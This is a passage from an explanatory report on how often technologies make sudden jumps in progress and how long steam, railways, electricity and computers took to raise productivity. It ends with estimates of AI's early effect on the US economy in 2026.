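This method could cover technologies with no usable data, but it didn't apply a consistent definition of a jump. For rockets, Sempere cited a new nozzle that raised efficiency from 2% to 64%, the kind of improvement AI Impacts measured. For petroleum, Sempere's reason was that the industry "took off" around 1850, which could mean a surge in use without any sudden improvement in the technology. Radar developed extremely fast during the Second World War, but fast progress can still be smooth. A reader also questioned the entry for transistors, pointing out that the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept improving at almost the same rate when the type of transistor Sempere meant appeared in 1959.

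Sempere suspected that someone interested in jumps would see too many of them, but may also have missed some in unfamiliar subjects. Sempere admitted to knowing little about chromatography (a way of separating mixtures), bladed weapons and automation, and to being especially unsure about oscilloscopes. Sempere rated three of those four "probably not".

### From 24% to about 10%

Twelve big jumps among 50 technologies is a rate of 24%. Even if every judgement was right and the list was a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 14% to 37%, because a sample of 50 is small.

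Sempere then guessed that a thorough investigation would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust. That leaves four in 50, or 8%. Sempere rounded this to about 10% as a starting estimate, then raised it for AI.

The AI Impacts totals give mixed support for the guess of a third. Ten of the 29 events that caused large jumps caused robust ones, which is about a third, but 12 of the 15 trends with a large jump had a robust one, which is 80%. The 80% may be the better match because Sempere counted technologies, not events, but it would put the final share at 19%, which is probably too high. Sempere judged which jumps were "big" from a quick impression, while AI Impacts calculated which were "large".

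Sempere also estimated the yearly chance of a jump. For the technologies with big jumps, the average wait from first mention to jump was 1,055 years, which implies a chance of about 0.1% a year. Leaving out printing, and counting from 1750 or when the technology began, whichever was later, cut the average wait to 88 years and raised the chance to about 1% a year. But this includes only technologies that did jump. If one technology in ten ever has a large, robust jump, the yearly chance for a technology picked at random is about 0.1%.

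That matches the AI Impacts figure, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. AI Impacts averaged over much longer histories and used a sample chosen for its jumps, while Sempere's result depends on the guess of one third.

### The dispute over broad and narrow technologies

A researcher from AI Impacts replied that 10% seemed reasonable but might be too high. The researcher described the original investigation as a series of filters. People suggested technologies, and a brief check removed the weak candidates before the team collected data and calculated jumps. The 32% is the share of trends that passed the last stages, among those that survived the earlier ones. Sempere had instead estimated the share of ordinary technologies that would look promising enough to investigate.

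Eight of Sempere's technologies were also AI Impacts cases. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly having big jumps and the eighth as possibly having a medium one. AI Impacts had found jumps in three of the eight, all large and robust. Leaving out the eighth makes that three in seven, or 43%. Applying that rate to Sempere's 12 big jumps gives about five technologies in 50, or 10%, which supports Sempere's rough figure.

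The researcher's doubt was about what counts as one technology. A broad category such as robotics contains many narrower technologies, and it qualifies if any one of them ever jumped. If each narrow technology has a chance *p* of a jump, and the chances are independent, a category containing *k* of them has this chance of at least one:

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

If each of ten technologies in a category independently has a 5% chance of a jump, the category has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. A large share of broad fields could therefore have jumps even if few narrow technologies do.

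Sempere replied that eight cases were too few to worry about. If the true share were 32%, the chance of finding exactly two jumps in eight cases would be 28%, and the chance of finding exactly three would be 27%, so three in eight was about what one would expect. That is correct, but three in eight also fits many other true shares, from about 9% to 76% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Sempere also divided the 50 technologies into 21 broad ones and 29 narrow ones:

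| Judgement | Broad technologies | Narrow technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Big jump | 5 (24%) | 7 (24%) |
| Medium jump | 6 (29%) | 3 (10%) |
| Small jump | 3 (14%) | 8 (28%) |
| Probably none | 7 (33%) | 11 (38%) |

Broad technologies had no more big jumps than narrow ones, though they had more medium ones. Sempere suggested that a broad field offers more places for a jump to happen, but that each jump moves the whole field less. For example, if one-tenth of a field becomes three times as productive, the average rises by only 20%.

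The comparison is too small to be conclusive, and Sempere sorted the technologies by intuition, counting aluminium as broad and spaceflight as narrow. The AI Impacts objection still holds in principle. A jump is more likely to turn up somewhere in aviation than in the cost of carrying one passenger a mile.

### What a proper random sample would need

Grace listed a more random sample of trends as future work. Wikipedia's list is a useful start, but its editors write about technologies that became well known, and Sempere thought it might favour those familiar to English speakers. A better list would include obscure and failed technologies and define them all at a similar level of detail, so that a broad field like "robotics" did not count the same as a single product like "condoms".

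Researchers would also have to choose the metrics before seeing the data. Otherwise they could pick whichever of a ship's length, weight or speed happened to jump. They should use the same number of metrics for each technology, including at least one for cost or overall performance, and state the period each trend covers. A fixed rule for extending past trends would stop them from choosing a curve after seeing the result. Where the rule left room for judgement, several people could judge the same cases separately. The AI Impacts researcher liked the idea of having different people do similar investigations to see whether their results agreed.

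Researchers would have to keep technologies without good data in the count as unknowns. Dropping them without saying so would present a result about well-measured technologies as a result about all technologies. Suppose researchers sample 300 technologies, find usable records for 150, and see a large, robust jump in 12 of those. The share is 8% if the other 150 jumped at the same rate, 4% if none of them jumped, and much higher than 8% if many did.

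The sample would also need to be large. If the true share is 8%, a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Reducing the margin to three points would require more than 300 technologies with usable data, about eight times the number of trends that AI Impacts examined in five years.

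## What do large datasets on cost and performance show?

Several research groups have collected yearly records for dozens of technologies without looking for jumps. In most of the cost records, cost falls by a fairly steady percentage each year, and no single year brings close to a century of progress. Researchers who track the best product on the market, instead of an industry's average cost, find a much more uneven pattern, with years of no progress between improvements.

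### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year:

*cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−gt)*

The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule in 1936, in which cost depends on experience and not on time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative output, meaning everything made so far, doubles:

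*cost = a × X^b*

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit, *X* is the number of units made so far, and *b* is a negative number. Each doubling of *X* multiplies the cost by 2^*b*, so the saving per doubling, known as the learning rate, is 1 − 2^*b*. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses these formulas to project the cost of fusion power plant parts. But *The structure of technological learning* (2026) warns that the learning rate of a very new technology is either impossible to measure or highly uncertain.

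Suppose batteries cost $100 each when a company has made 1,000 of them, and the learning rate is 20%. The cost will be $80 after 2,000 batteries and $64 after 4,000. If cumulative output doubles every three years, the cost falls by about 7% a year, and Moore's law fits just as well. The two laws give different predictions only when the growth rate of cumulative output changes. If cumulative output began doubling every year, Wright's law would predict a 20% yearly fall in cost, while Moore's law would still predict 7%.

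Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. Each had between 10 and 39 years of unbroken data. The researchers fitted each law to the data up to some past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two laws gave similar results because output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction.

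These yearly falls can add up to a large drop, as they did for solar modules. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the inflation-adjusted price of modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, a factor of about 2,330. Since 1980 the price has fallen by an average of about 10% a year.

### How far the forecasts miss

Even a steady trend gives only a rough forecast. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost six cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of three to twelve cents. For 2030 they predicted two cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

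Farmer and Lafond explained why such errors grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

*ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + average yearly change + random shock*

In a random walk with drift, the drift is the average yearly change in price. Shocks add up, because after an unexpected fall in price the next forecast starts from the new, lower price. A model with a fixed trend line instead predicts that the price will soon return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

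They tested the model on 53 technologies by using six years of data at a time to forecast up to twenty years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. (About a fifth of these were for American milk, which had a 79-year record, but giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall result.) In the basic model, the average squared error grows in proportion to:

*t + t² ÷ m*

Here *t* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from new shocks, and the second from misjudging the trend. For a twenty-year forecast from five past changes, the terms are 20 and 80, so four-fifths of the squared error comes from misjudging the trend. A technology can end up far from its forecast without ever jumping, because the record was too short to estimate its usual pace accurately.

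The errors were larger than this basic model predicts, because a year of unusually fast progress tended to precede another. Farmer and Lafond adjusted the model to allow for that. Their figures for solar modules give a best forecast of 37% of today's price after ten years, with a 95% range from about 9% to 160%. Each end of that range is nearly 15 years of average progress away from the best forecast, so a decade of ordinary variation could put solar prices more than ten years ahead of the trend.

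A jump within a single year is a different matter. Farmer and Lafond list the standard deviation of each technology's yearly changes, which measures how much those changes typically vary. Dividing it by the average yearly change converts it into years of progress. It also sets a strict limit on the biggest surprise in the record, because in a list of *n* numbers with standard deviation *s*, none can differ from the average by more than:

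*s × (n − 1) ÷ √n*

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Standard deviation (years of progress) | Biggest one-year surprise possible (years of progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 1.0 | 3 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.5 | 3 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 0.8 | 5 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 1.5 | 8 |
| Primary aluminium | 2% | 4 | 24 |

So none of the first four records contains a year with even ten years' worth of progress at the technology's average rate. Aluminium could have had such a year, but its cost fell so slowly that a 20% drop would be enough, and a change in the price of electricity or ore could easily cause that.

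These limits compare each year with the average for the whole record, while AI Impacts compares a new value with the trend before it, which may have been slower. If sequencing costs had at first fallen at half their average rate, AI Impacts would by its method count a year that brought four average years of progress as eight. Farmer and Lafond found several clear changes of trend in their data, but these were too few and too small to ruin the forecasts.

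The errors go in both directions. In Farmer and Lafond's longest forecasts, technologies improved slightly more slowly than predicted, though there were few of these forecasts. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a test on six energy technologies in which costs tended to fall faster than in both expert forecasts and forecasts based on the two laws.

### Studies that find breaks and steps

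In 1986 the management researchers Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson argued that long periods of gradual improvement in technology alternate with sudden breaks. They studied airlines, cement and minicomputers (computers smaller and cheaper than mainframes). AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, a summary of their paper, reports that the evidence supported their main predictions about how breaks affect an industry's firms. But the airlines never faced a break that made existing firms' skills obsolete, so the evidence on what happens after such a break comes from only the other two industries.

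Anderson and Tushman then compared cement, glass and minicomputers, with records for cement going back to 1888. They reported in 1990 that most of the technical progress they observed came after a break but before the industry had settled on a standard design. They also found that the version that caused the break never became the standard. This fits the link between jumps and faster growth in the AI Impacts data, since much of the gain came from improving the new technology after it appeared.

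Another common theory is that each technology follows an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow while engineers learn how to use the technology, speeds up as money and researchers arrive, and slows again near a physical limit. In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found irregular steps instead of a single S-curve, so a technology could still improve after a flat stretch. In later work, they gave the example of gas-discharge lamps, which stagnated and fell behind arc lamps, then improved substantially after almost twenty years and retook the lead.

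Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, built Step And Wait, a model of this pattern. One part predicts how long a technology's performance will stay flat, and the other predicts the size of the next step. They tested the model on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer monitors and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year, then tried to predict the last five years.

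Their step model had a median error of 0.20, against 0.27 to 0.45 for Moore's law and three S-shaped curves. But predicting no change for five years gave an error of 0.24, which also beat all four smooth curves. The step model's error fell to 0.13 when it included other information, such as the number of competing technologies. Measured as a percentage of performance, though, its error was then no lower than that of Moore's law or two of the S-curves. It also failed badly on LED lighting, with an error of 1.39. The study is good evidence that the best product improves unevenly, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict the steps.

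Knowing more about the products on the market may not help predict the years in which the best available performance will advance. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested this with data from 2005 to 2023. One model used four facts about the history of the performance record, and another added twenty facts about the products. The second model's predictions were less accurate in most years, and when it gave an advance a high probability, that probability tended to be too high.

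### Why the same technology can look smooth or stepped

Nagy and colleagues, like Farmer and Lafond, mostly used the average cost across an industry, while Sood and colleagues used the best performance of any product and left out its price.

An industry's average cost can fall smoothly even if each factory's cost falls suddenly. Suppose ten equal factories each make cloth for $10 a yard, and a new machine cuts that to $5. If one factory installs the machine each year, the industry's average cost falls by only 50 cents a year for ten years. The saw gin took about five years to reach almost every Mississippi plantation, so the average cost of ginning there would also have fallen more gradually than any one planter's.

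Averaging over a calendar year has a smaller effect. If a product costs $100 until the end of June and $50 after that, its yearly averages are $100, $75 and $50, so a single drop looks like two years of steady decline. Farmer and Lafond point out that many of their figures are yearly averages, which may partly explain why fast years tended to cluster. Yearly averaging can't hide a very large jump. If the price had dropped from $100 to $1, the averages would be $100, $50.50 and $1, which still looks like a collapse.

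Records for the best product move in steps even when nobody makes a breakthrough, because a record can only stay the same or improve. Suppose 1,000 people drawn at random from the same population each throw a ball once. The first throw sets a record, the second has a one-in-two chance of beating it, the third has a one-in-three chance of beating both, and so on. On average there will be seven or eight records, with longer and longer waits between them, even though later throwers are no better on average than earlier ones.

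*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) found that records had flat periods and steps in all nine of its datasets, which include superconductors, programming contests and Formula 1 racing. New records came quickly in some fields and after long gaps in others. The average attempt usually improved too, though modestly, so chance doesn't fully explain the new records. But steps in a record aren't enough to show that the underlying technology jumped.

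Most of the steps would not count as jumps by the AI Impacts definition either. Sood and colleagues estimate that an average step in optical storage multiplies the density of data by 3.6, after a wait of nearly eleven years. At the technology's average rate, a gain that large takes about eleven years, so subtracting the wait leaves a jump of zero years, even though the step looks abrupt on a graph. To count as a ten-year jump after the same wait, the step would have to multiply the density by almost twelve.

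### What the datasets can reveal about rare, large jumps

The cost datasets leave out many of the technologies most likely to have jumped. Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of data in the same unit. An invention that does something new has no earlier cost to compare it with. The early cotton gins would be excluded because nobody recorded their costs every year. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because their costs were not clearly falling, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Of the remaining 53, 39 were chemicals, plastics or metals.

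Within those limits, the data are good evidence against frequent jumps in cost. The 53 records contain about 950 yearly changes. The calculation used in the table above shows that none of those changes can have been anywhere near a hundred years ahead of the technology's own average.

Finding no large jumps in 950 changes doesn't show that such jumps never happen. AI Impacts estimated about one large, robust jump per thousand years in the trends it studied. At that rate, a dataset of this size would have a 39% chance of containing none. Even a rate three times as high would be barely compatible with the data, and a technology would then have roughly a one-in-four chance of a large jump in a century. The data from Nagy and colleagues can't narrow the range of plausible rates much, because they overlap heavily with Farmer and Lafond's.

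Sood and colleagues have a similar amount of data, 804 years in total, so they too could easily have missed something that happens once in a thousand years. Anderson and Tushman's records are longer, with more than ninety years for cement, so they are more likely to include a rare break in any one industry. But three industries are far too few to show how common such breaks are.

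## How fast did steam, railways and electricity raise productivity?

Steam and electricity took decades to raise productivity much. Steam made its largest contribution to British growth 80 to 100 years after James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769, and American factories gained most from electricity about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. Railways had an effect sooner, but economists disagree about its size. Estimates of what the United States would have lost without railways in 1890 range from about 3% of national output to more than a quarter.

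A technology's cost or performance over time is a poor guide to how much it raises productivity, because that also depends on how many people use it and what they would have used instead. Economic historians account for this in two main ways.

### Social saving and growth accounting

The social saving of an invention is the extra amount a society would have had to pay, in a given year, to do everything it did that year without the invention. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, gives the formula:

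*social saving = (old cost per unit − new cost per unit) × number of units after the invention*

Leunig applies it to the Ford Model T. Between 1909 and 1916, Ford introduced the production line and cut the car's price by $786 in 1916 dollars. It sold 577,036 of them in 1916, so the social saving that year was:

*$786 × 577,036 = about $454 million*

That was about 1% of American GDP, from one company's new way of making one product.

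The formula usually overstates the benefit. Many people who bought a Model T in 1916 would not have bought one at the 1909 price, so the cheaper car was worth less than $786 to them. If sales double whenever the price halves, the true benefit is only about half of the social saving, according to Leunig's equations. Economists have therefore tended to treat a social saving as an upper limit.

Growth accounting starts from the growth in a country's output per worker and divides it among possible causes. Workers may have more equipment, or the country may have higher total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. For a single technology, the calculation is roughly:

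*contribution to yearly growth = (equipment's share of national income × yearly growth in equipment per worker) + yearly saving from cheaper equipment, as a share of GDP*

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) applied this method to British steam engines. Between 1870 and 1910, income from engines other than those on railways and ships made up about 2.2% of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. Over the same period, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. Britain had about 9.66 million steam horsepower in 1910, so the saving was £37.7 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that adds 0.05 points a year, for a total of 0.14.

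The saving of 1.84% is itself a social saving, measured against older steam engines. But growth accounting also gives steam credit for all the money people invested in engines, even though they would otherwise have invested some of it in something else, so it produces a higher figure than social saving does.

### Steam's long delay

In 1978, the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann made the best-known estimate of early steam power's economic value. According to Leunig, von Tunzelmann calculated that steam engines were worth about 0.2% of British GDP in 1800, and that Watt's improvements accounted for roughly half of this.

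Crafts extended the estimates to 1910 and added railways, which ran on steam. The figures are percentage points of yearly growth in output per worker.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The published version of the study, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), dates the peak of steam's contribution to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Crafts calls the contribution modest, but at its peak it was large for a single technology. The study's growth figures imply that British output per worker rose by about 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873, and steam's contribution in its best two decades was roughly a third of that rate.

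Steam was slow to raise productivity partly because Britain had few engines. Steam caught up with water power only in 1830, when each supplied about 160,000 horsepower and steam engines made up around 1.5% of the country's capital. Many mill owners had no reason to switch, because water was still cheap. Even the spinning machines that transformed the cotton industry first ran on other kinds of power.

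Steam engines also needed decades of improvement. Watt's design used less than half as much coal per horsepower as Thomas Newcomen's earlier engines. High-pressure engines eventually cut coal use to a sixth of Newcomen's level, but they needed stronger boilers, and textile mills could not run them profitably until after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. In areas with cheap coal, a typical mill owner paid £20.40 a year per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830, and £8 by 1870.

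Railways contributed to growth sooner. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the country's railways were worth 30% of a year's GDP. Their contribution peaked within forty years of the first line's opening. Railways benefited from the sixty years of work already done on Watt's engine.

In *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, Bottomley (2024) argues that the standard estimates of steam power are too low. They rely partly on reports by factory inspectors, who missed many workplaces. In Suffolk, the inspectors' 1870 report lists three silk factories with 630 workers, but the census a few months later counted 1,708 people in silk manufacturing. Bottomley compiled a new list of the engines installed in Suffolk and found far more steam power than earlier estimates implied.

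Missing engines would probably change the size of steam's contribution more than its timing. If Britain had twice as many engines in every period, the figures for stationary engines would double, but the combined peak would still come after 1850. Bottomley's other main objection is that even in rural Suffolk, some businesses could get the power they needed only from steam. This is a more serious problem for the social-saving method, because if nothing could have replaced an engine, there is no alternative cost to put into the formula. Growth accounting avoids part of this problem, because the contribution from extra equipment doesn't depend on what else could have supplied the power.

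### What American railways replaced

Railways carried most American freight by 1890. Fogel (1962) pointed out in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* that this didn't show, as many historians thought, that the economy could hardly have grown without them. If railways and canals offered nearly the same service, a slightly lower price would have been enough for railways to take almost all the traffic. The country would have gained only that small difference in price.

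Fogel therefore compared the actual cost of moving goods in 1890 with the cost of moving the same goods between the same places by water and wagon. According to Leunig, he concluded in 1964 that railways were worth at most 4.7% of national output. That figure doesn't allow for how people would have adapted without railways. In a separate estimate for farm goods moved within regions, Fogel assumed that Americans would have built 5,000 more miles of canals, improved more roads and stopped farming some remote land. These assumptions cut the estimated saving on those shipments to as little as 0.8% of national output. He used detailed maps to plan the canals.

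The 4.7% is low mainly because the United States already had canals and other waterways. If wagons had been the only alternative to railways, the social saving would have been more than a third of national income. Estimates for Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, are about 20% to 40%. Estimates for the same country also vary with researchers' judgements. Albert Fishlow's estimate for American railways in 1890 was about twice Fogel's.

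Fogel's method leaves out what cheaper transport does for other industries. The economic historian Paul David objected in 1969 that some businesses could produce more cheaply if they sold to a larger market. Leunig gives the example of Sears, whose 1897 mail-order catalogue offered perhaps 40,000 products. Sears could buy in bulk and keep its prices low only because railways delivered its goods quickly and reliably across the country. David thought such effects might make the benefits ten times as large, but he did not estimate them for any industry.

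Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, measured how railways changed each county's "market access", or how cheaply it could trade with every other county, weighted by the size of those markets. A new line could help a distant county by connecting it to more customers, or hurt a river port by giving its customers another choice. They estimated that without railways American farmland would have been worth 60% less. This is equivalent to losing 3.2% of national output a year, close to Fogel's result.

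Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, used a similar measure of market access but didn't assume, as Fogel and Donaldson and Hornbeck had, that businesses everywhere were already the right size. Under that assumption, one more dollar's worth of labour and materials would produce exactly one more dollar's worth of goods. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that manufacturers' costs averaged only about 80% of their revenue, and took this as a sign that many businesses were too small, perhaps because the owners couldn't borrow enough to expand or kept their prices high.

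Suppose a furniture maker spends $80 on inputs for every $100 of furniture. A railway then brings orders from new customers for another $1,000 of furniture, which takes $800 of extra inputs. The economy gains $200 on top of any savings on transport. The earlier studies assumed that the extra inputs would cost $1,000, so they would have counted no gain.

The estimates for 1890 are as follows.

| Estimate | Loss without railways | How the loss arises |
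|---|---|---|
| Fogel | at most 4.7% of output | Moving goods costs more |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | 3.2% of output | Land is worth less |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | 5.5% of productivity | Work moves to counties where extra inputs produce less |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same real wages | 26.7% of productivity | The whole country uses far fewer inputs |

The losses that Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate come on top of the higher cost of transport, which they put at 2.7%, based on Fogel's work. With an unchanged population, the two add up to 8.2%, three times the transport cost alone.

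Most of the gap between 5.5% and 26.7% comes from a different question about population. In the larger estimate, people leave or never immigrate until wages buy as much as they did with railways, which leaves the country with 66% fewer people. Hornbeck and Rotemberg give a rough check on most of this loss:

*0.132 × 1.11 × 1.6 = 0.234*

Here 0.132 is the average gap between what inputs produce and what they cost, as a share of revenue. The logarithm of inputs falls by 1.11, which reduces inputs to about a third of their actual level. The last number adjusts for businesses selling materials to one another, which makes total sales larger than final output. A logarithmic fall of 0.234 is a loss of about 21%. Differences between counties account for the rest.

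The 26.7% therefore mainly measures how much smaller the American economy would have been. By assumption, the remaining workers would have been no poorer. If everyone had stayed, measured productivity would have fallen by only 5.5%, but workers would have been about a third worse off, since they would have crowded into fewer places and paid more for goods. The answer is probably between these extremes. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that if the population had been one-third smaller, roughly what it would have been without immigrants and their children, productivity would have been 14% lower and workers 22% worse off.

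These results still depend on the gap between costs and revenue. Without the gap, the method would show no losses beyond those earlier researchers had counted. If the gap existed only in manufacturing, the largest estimate would fall from 26.7% to 16.5%.

Even by the largest estimate, the gain was gradual. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also calculated that the country's productivity in 1890 would have been 22.3% lower with only the railways of 1850, 15.6% lower with those of 1860, 9.9% lower with those of 1870 and 2.6% lower with those of 1880. The lines built in any one decade thus added at most about seven percentage points, or 0.7 points for each year of building.

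### Why factories had to be rebuilt for electricity

Electric motors had clear advantages over steam engines, but factory owners could not get most of those advantages simply by replacing their engines with motors. Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, usually near the ceiling. Belts ran down from the shaft to each machine, and other belts and shafts carried power to other floors. The shafts wasted energy through friction and had to keep turning even when only a few machines were in use. A broken shaft could stop a whole section of the factory. Owners put the machines that needed the most power close to the engine, even if this meant moving half-finished goods back and forth between floors.

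At first, many factory owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. Others used several motors, each turning a shorter shaft for a group of machines. This saved some energy and gave them more freedom, but the building and the order of work stayed much the same.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Workers could then arrange machines in the order in which they used them, and stop one without stopping the others. Without heavy shafts overhead, builders could put up cheaper single-storey factories with better light and room for cranes. But an owner needed a new building to get all these benefits, and the old one often still worked well. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, cited David's account to argue that electricity allowed a different kind of factory only if manufacturers were willing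 to redesign.

Factories switched to electric motors slowly at first. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They reached about half around 1920. Fast-growing industries that were building new factories switched first, since a new factory had no old layout to abandon. In the 1920s, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the decade before, and the economist Paul David attributed roughly half of this acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

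### General-purpose technologies and the J-curve

Economists call steam and electricity "general-purpose technologies". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) lists three marks of such a technology: people use it widely, it prompts related inventions, and it keeps improving. The Model T production line greatly improved carmaking, while electric power changed how people made nearly everything. The related inventions help explain why the benefits take so long, since a motor is worth much more after somebody has designed the machines and buildings to go with it.

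In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described how this work can distort productivity figures. Suppose a company has 100 workers who make 1,000 chairs a month. If it moves ten of them off production to plan a new way of working, output falls to 900. The company still pays 100 people, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten planners are producing something valuable, but official statistics mostly don't count a better-organised company as output.

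When the plan is ready, all 100 workers go back to making chairs and produce 1,200 a month. Measured productivity is 20% higher than at the start. Part of this rise is the return on the months of planning, although all of it looks like a gain in efficiency that required no investment. On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs above its old level, in the shape of a J.

The same thing can happen across a whole economy if many companies reorganise at once. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, after counting the hidden investments that went with computers and software.

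The J-curve makes weak early productivity figures hard to interpret, because productivity can stay flat or fall both when a technology will never be worth much and when companies are still learning to use it. People can also use the theory to excuse any disappointing result as the bottom of the J. Early on, evidence of whether companies are reorganising, and whether the first to do so have begun to gain, is more useful than national productivity figures.

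### Have the delays become shorter?

The delay before a new technology has a large effect on growth seems to have shortened, but the evidence comes from only a few technologies. Crafts estimates the delay at about 80 years for steam in Britain and 40 for electricity in the United States.

Computers and communications equipment raised American productivity faster than steam ever raised Britain's. They contributed 0.68 percentage points a year between 1974 and 1990 and 1.79 points a year between 1996 and 2001, while steam contributed at most 0.38. Part of the difference comes from how American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. Crafts estimated that this adds a little under 0.2 points, so without it computers would be ahead of steam even in the earlier period.

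Economists were once puzzled that computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001) compared computers with steam and electricity and found that the contribution of computers was already relatively large before 1995. The puzzle arose because people had expected too much too soon.

The delay was shorter for computers, probably in part because they improved faster. The yearly cost of a steam horsepower in the United States took about seventy years to fall by 80%. The cost of computer memory has fallen by an average of 36% a year, which adds up to an 80% drop in about four years. Crafts also thinks that primitive science held back Watt's contemporaries, and notes that physicists didn't explain why high pressure worked so well until around 1850.

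But the length of a delay depends on the starting date chosen. Newcomen had a working steam engine by 1712, and counting from then would make steam's delay about 140 years instead of 80. For computers, the wait until the late 1990s was about 45 years from the first commercial machines and about 25 from the first microprocessor. Nobody can fit a reliable trend to three cases with such uncertain starting dates.

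A gain can also come quickly if one company controls everything that has to change. Ford could reorganise its factory without waiting for anyone else, and people already wanted its product. The saving reached 1% of GDP within seven years. Leunig suggests that new ways of making things may take effect faster than new products, though this one example is weak evidence for a general rule.

### AI's effect on the American economy by late 2026

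So far, AI has affected the American economy mainly through the money spent on building it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that building and equipping data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. He adds that rising share prices made investors richer and more willing to spend, and that the two effects together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

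The spending itself was much larger. By that quarter, investment in data centres and their equipment was about 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But roughly one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds to production abroad rather than in the United States. Higher interest rates also discouraged some other investment, such as housing.

The estimate comes from a model the Federal Reserve uses. In *What If?*, Furman warns that the model tends to produce small responses, partly because of its limitations. The estimate also depends on the assumption that companies import 75% of the extra investment, though Furman thinks the true share could be even higher.

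None of this measures what people gain from using AI, just as the demand added by railway builders' wages doesn't measure the gain from moving freight by rail. The size of the investment doesn't measure it either. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on the AI buildout from 2025 to 2032, more than was spent on the railway boom relative to the size of the economy. Fogel's argument about popularity applies to spending too, because a technology can attract heavy investment without being much better than the next best option.

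Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the estimate. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found that AI's effect on national productivity still appeared small in mid-2026. American productivity growth had picked up, but most of the increase came too early for generative AI to have caused it.

In an interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai, published in July as *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), Furman roughly estimated that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to American productivity since 2019. If nearly all of that came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, AI added about 0.14 points a year, several times what steam added each year in the first six decades after Watt. Furman's estimate is a guess rather than the result of growth accounting, so the comparison is only suggestive.

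Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same outlet that there had been no AI miracle. By his calculation, total factor productivity did not contribute to the growth in output per worker in 2024 and 2025, and it fell in 2026. This pattern is consistent with AI doing very little, but also with many companies being at the bottom of a J-curve.

Furman thinks companies now fall into three groups in their use of AI. Some have hired people to work out how to use it but have not yet benefited, so their productivity has fallen. Most have not used it on any real scale. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and are gaining a lot. As the others catch up, he expects yearly productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5%, well short of the 10% some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

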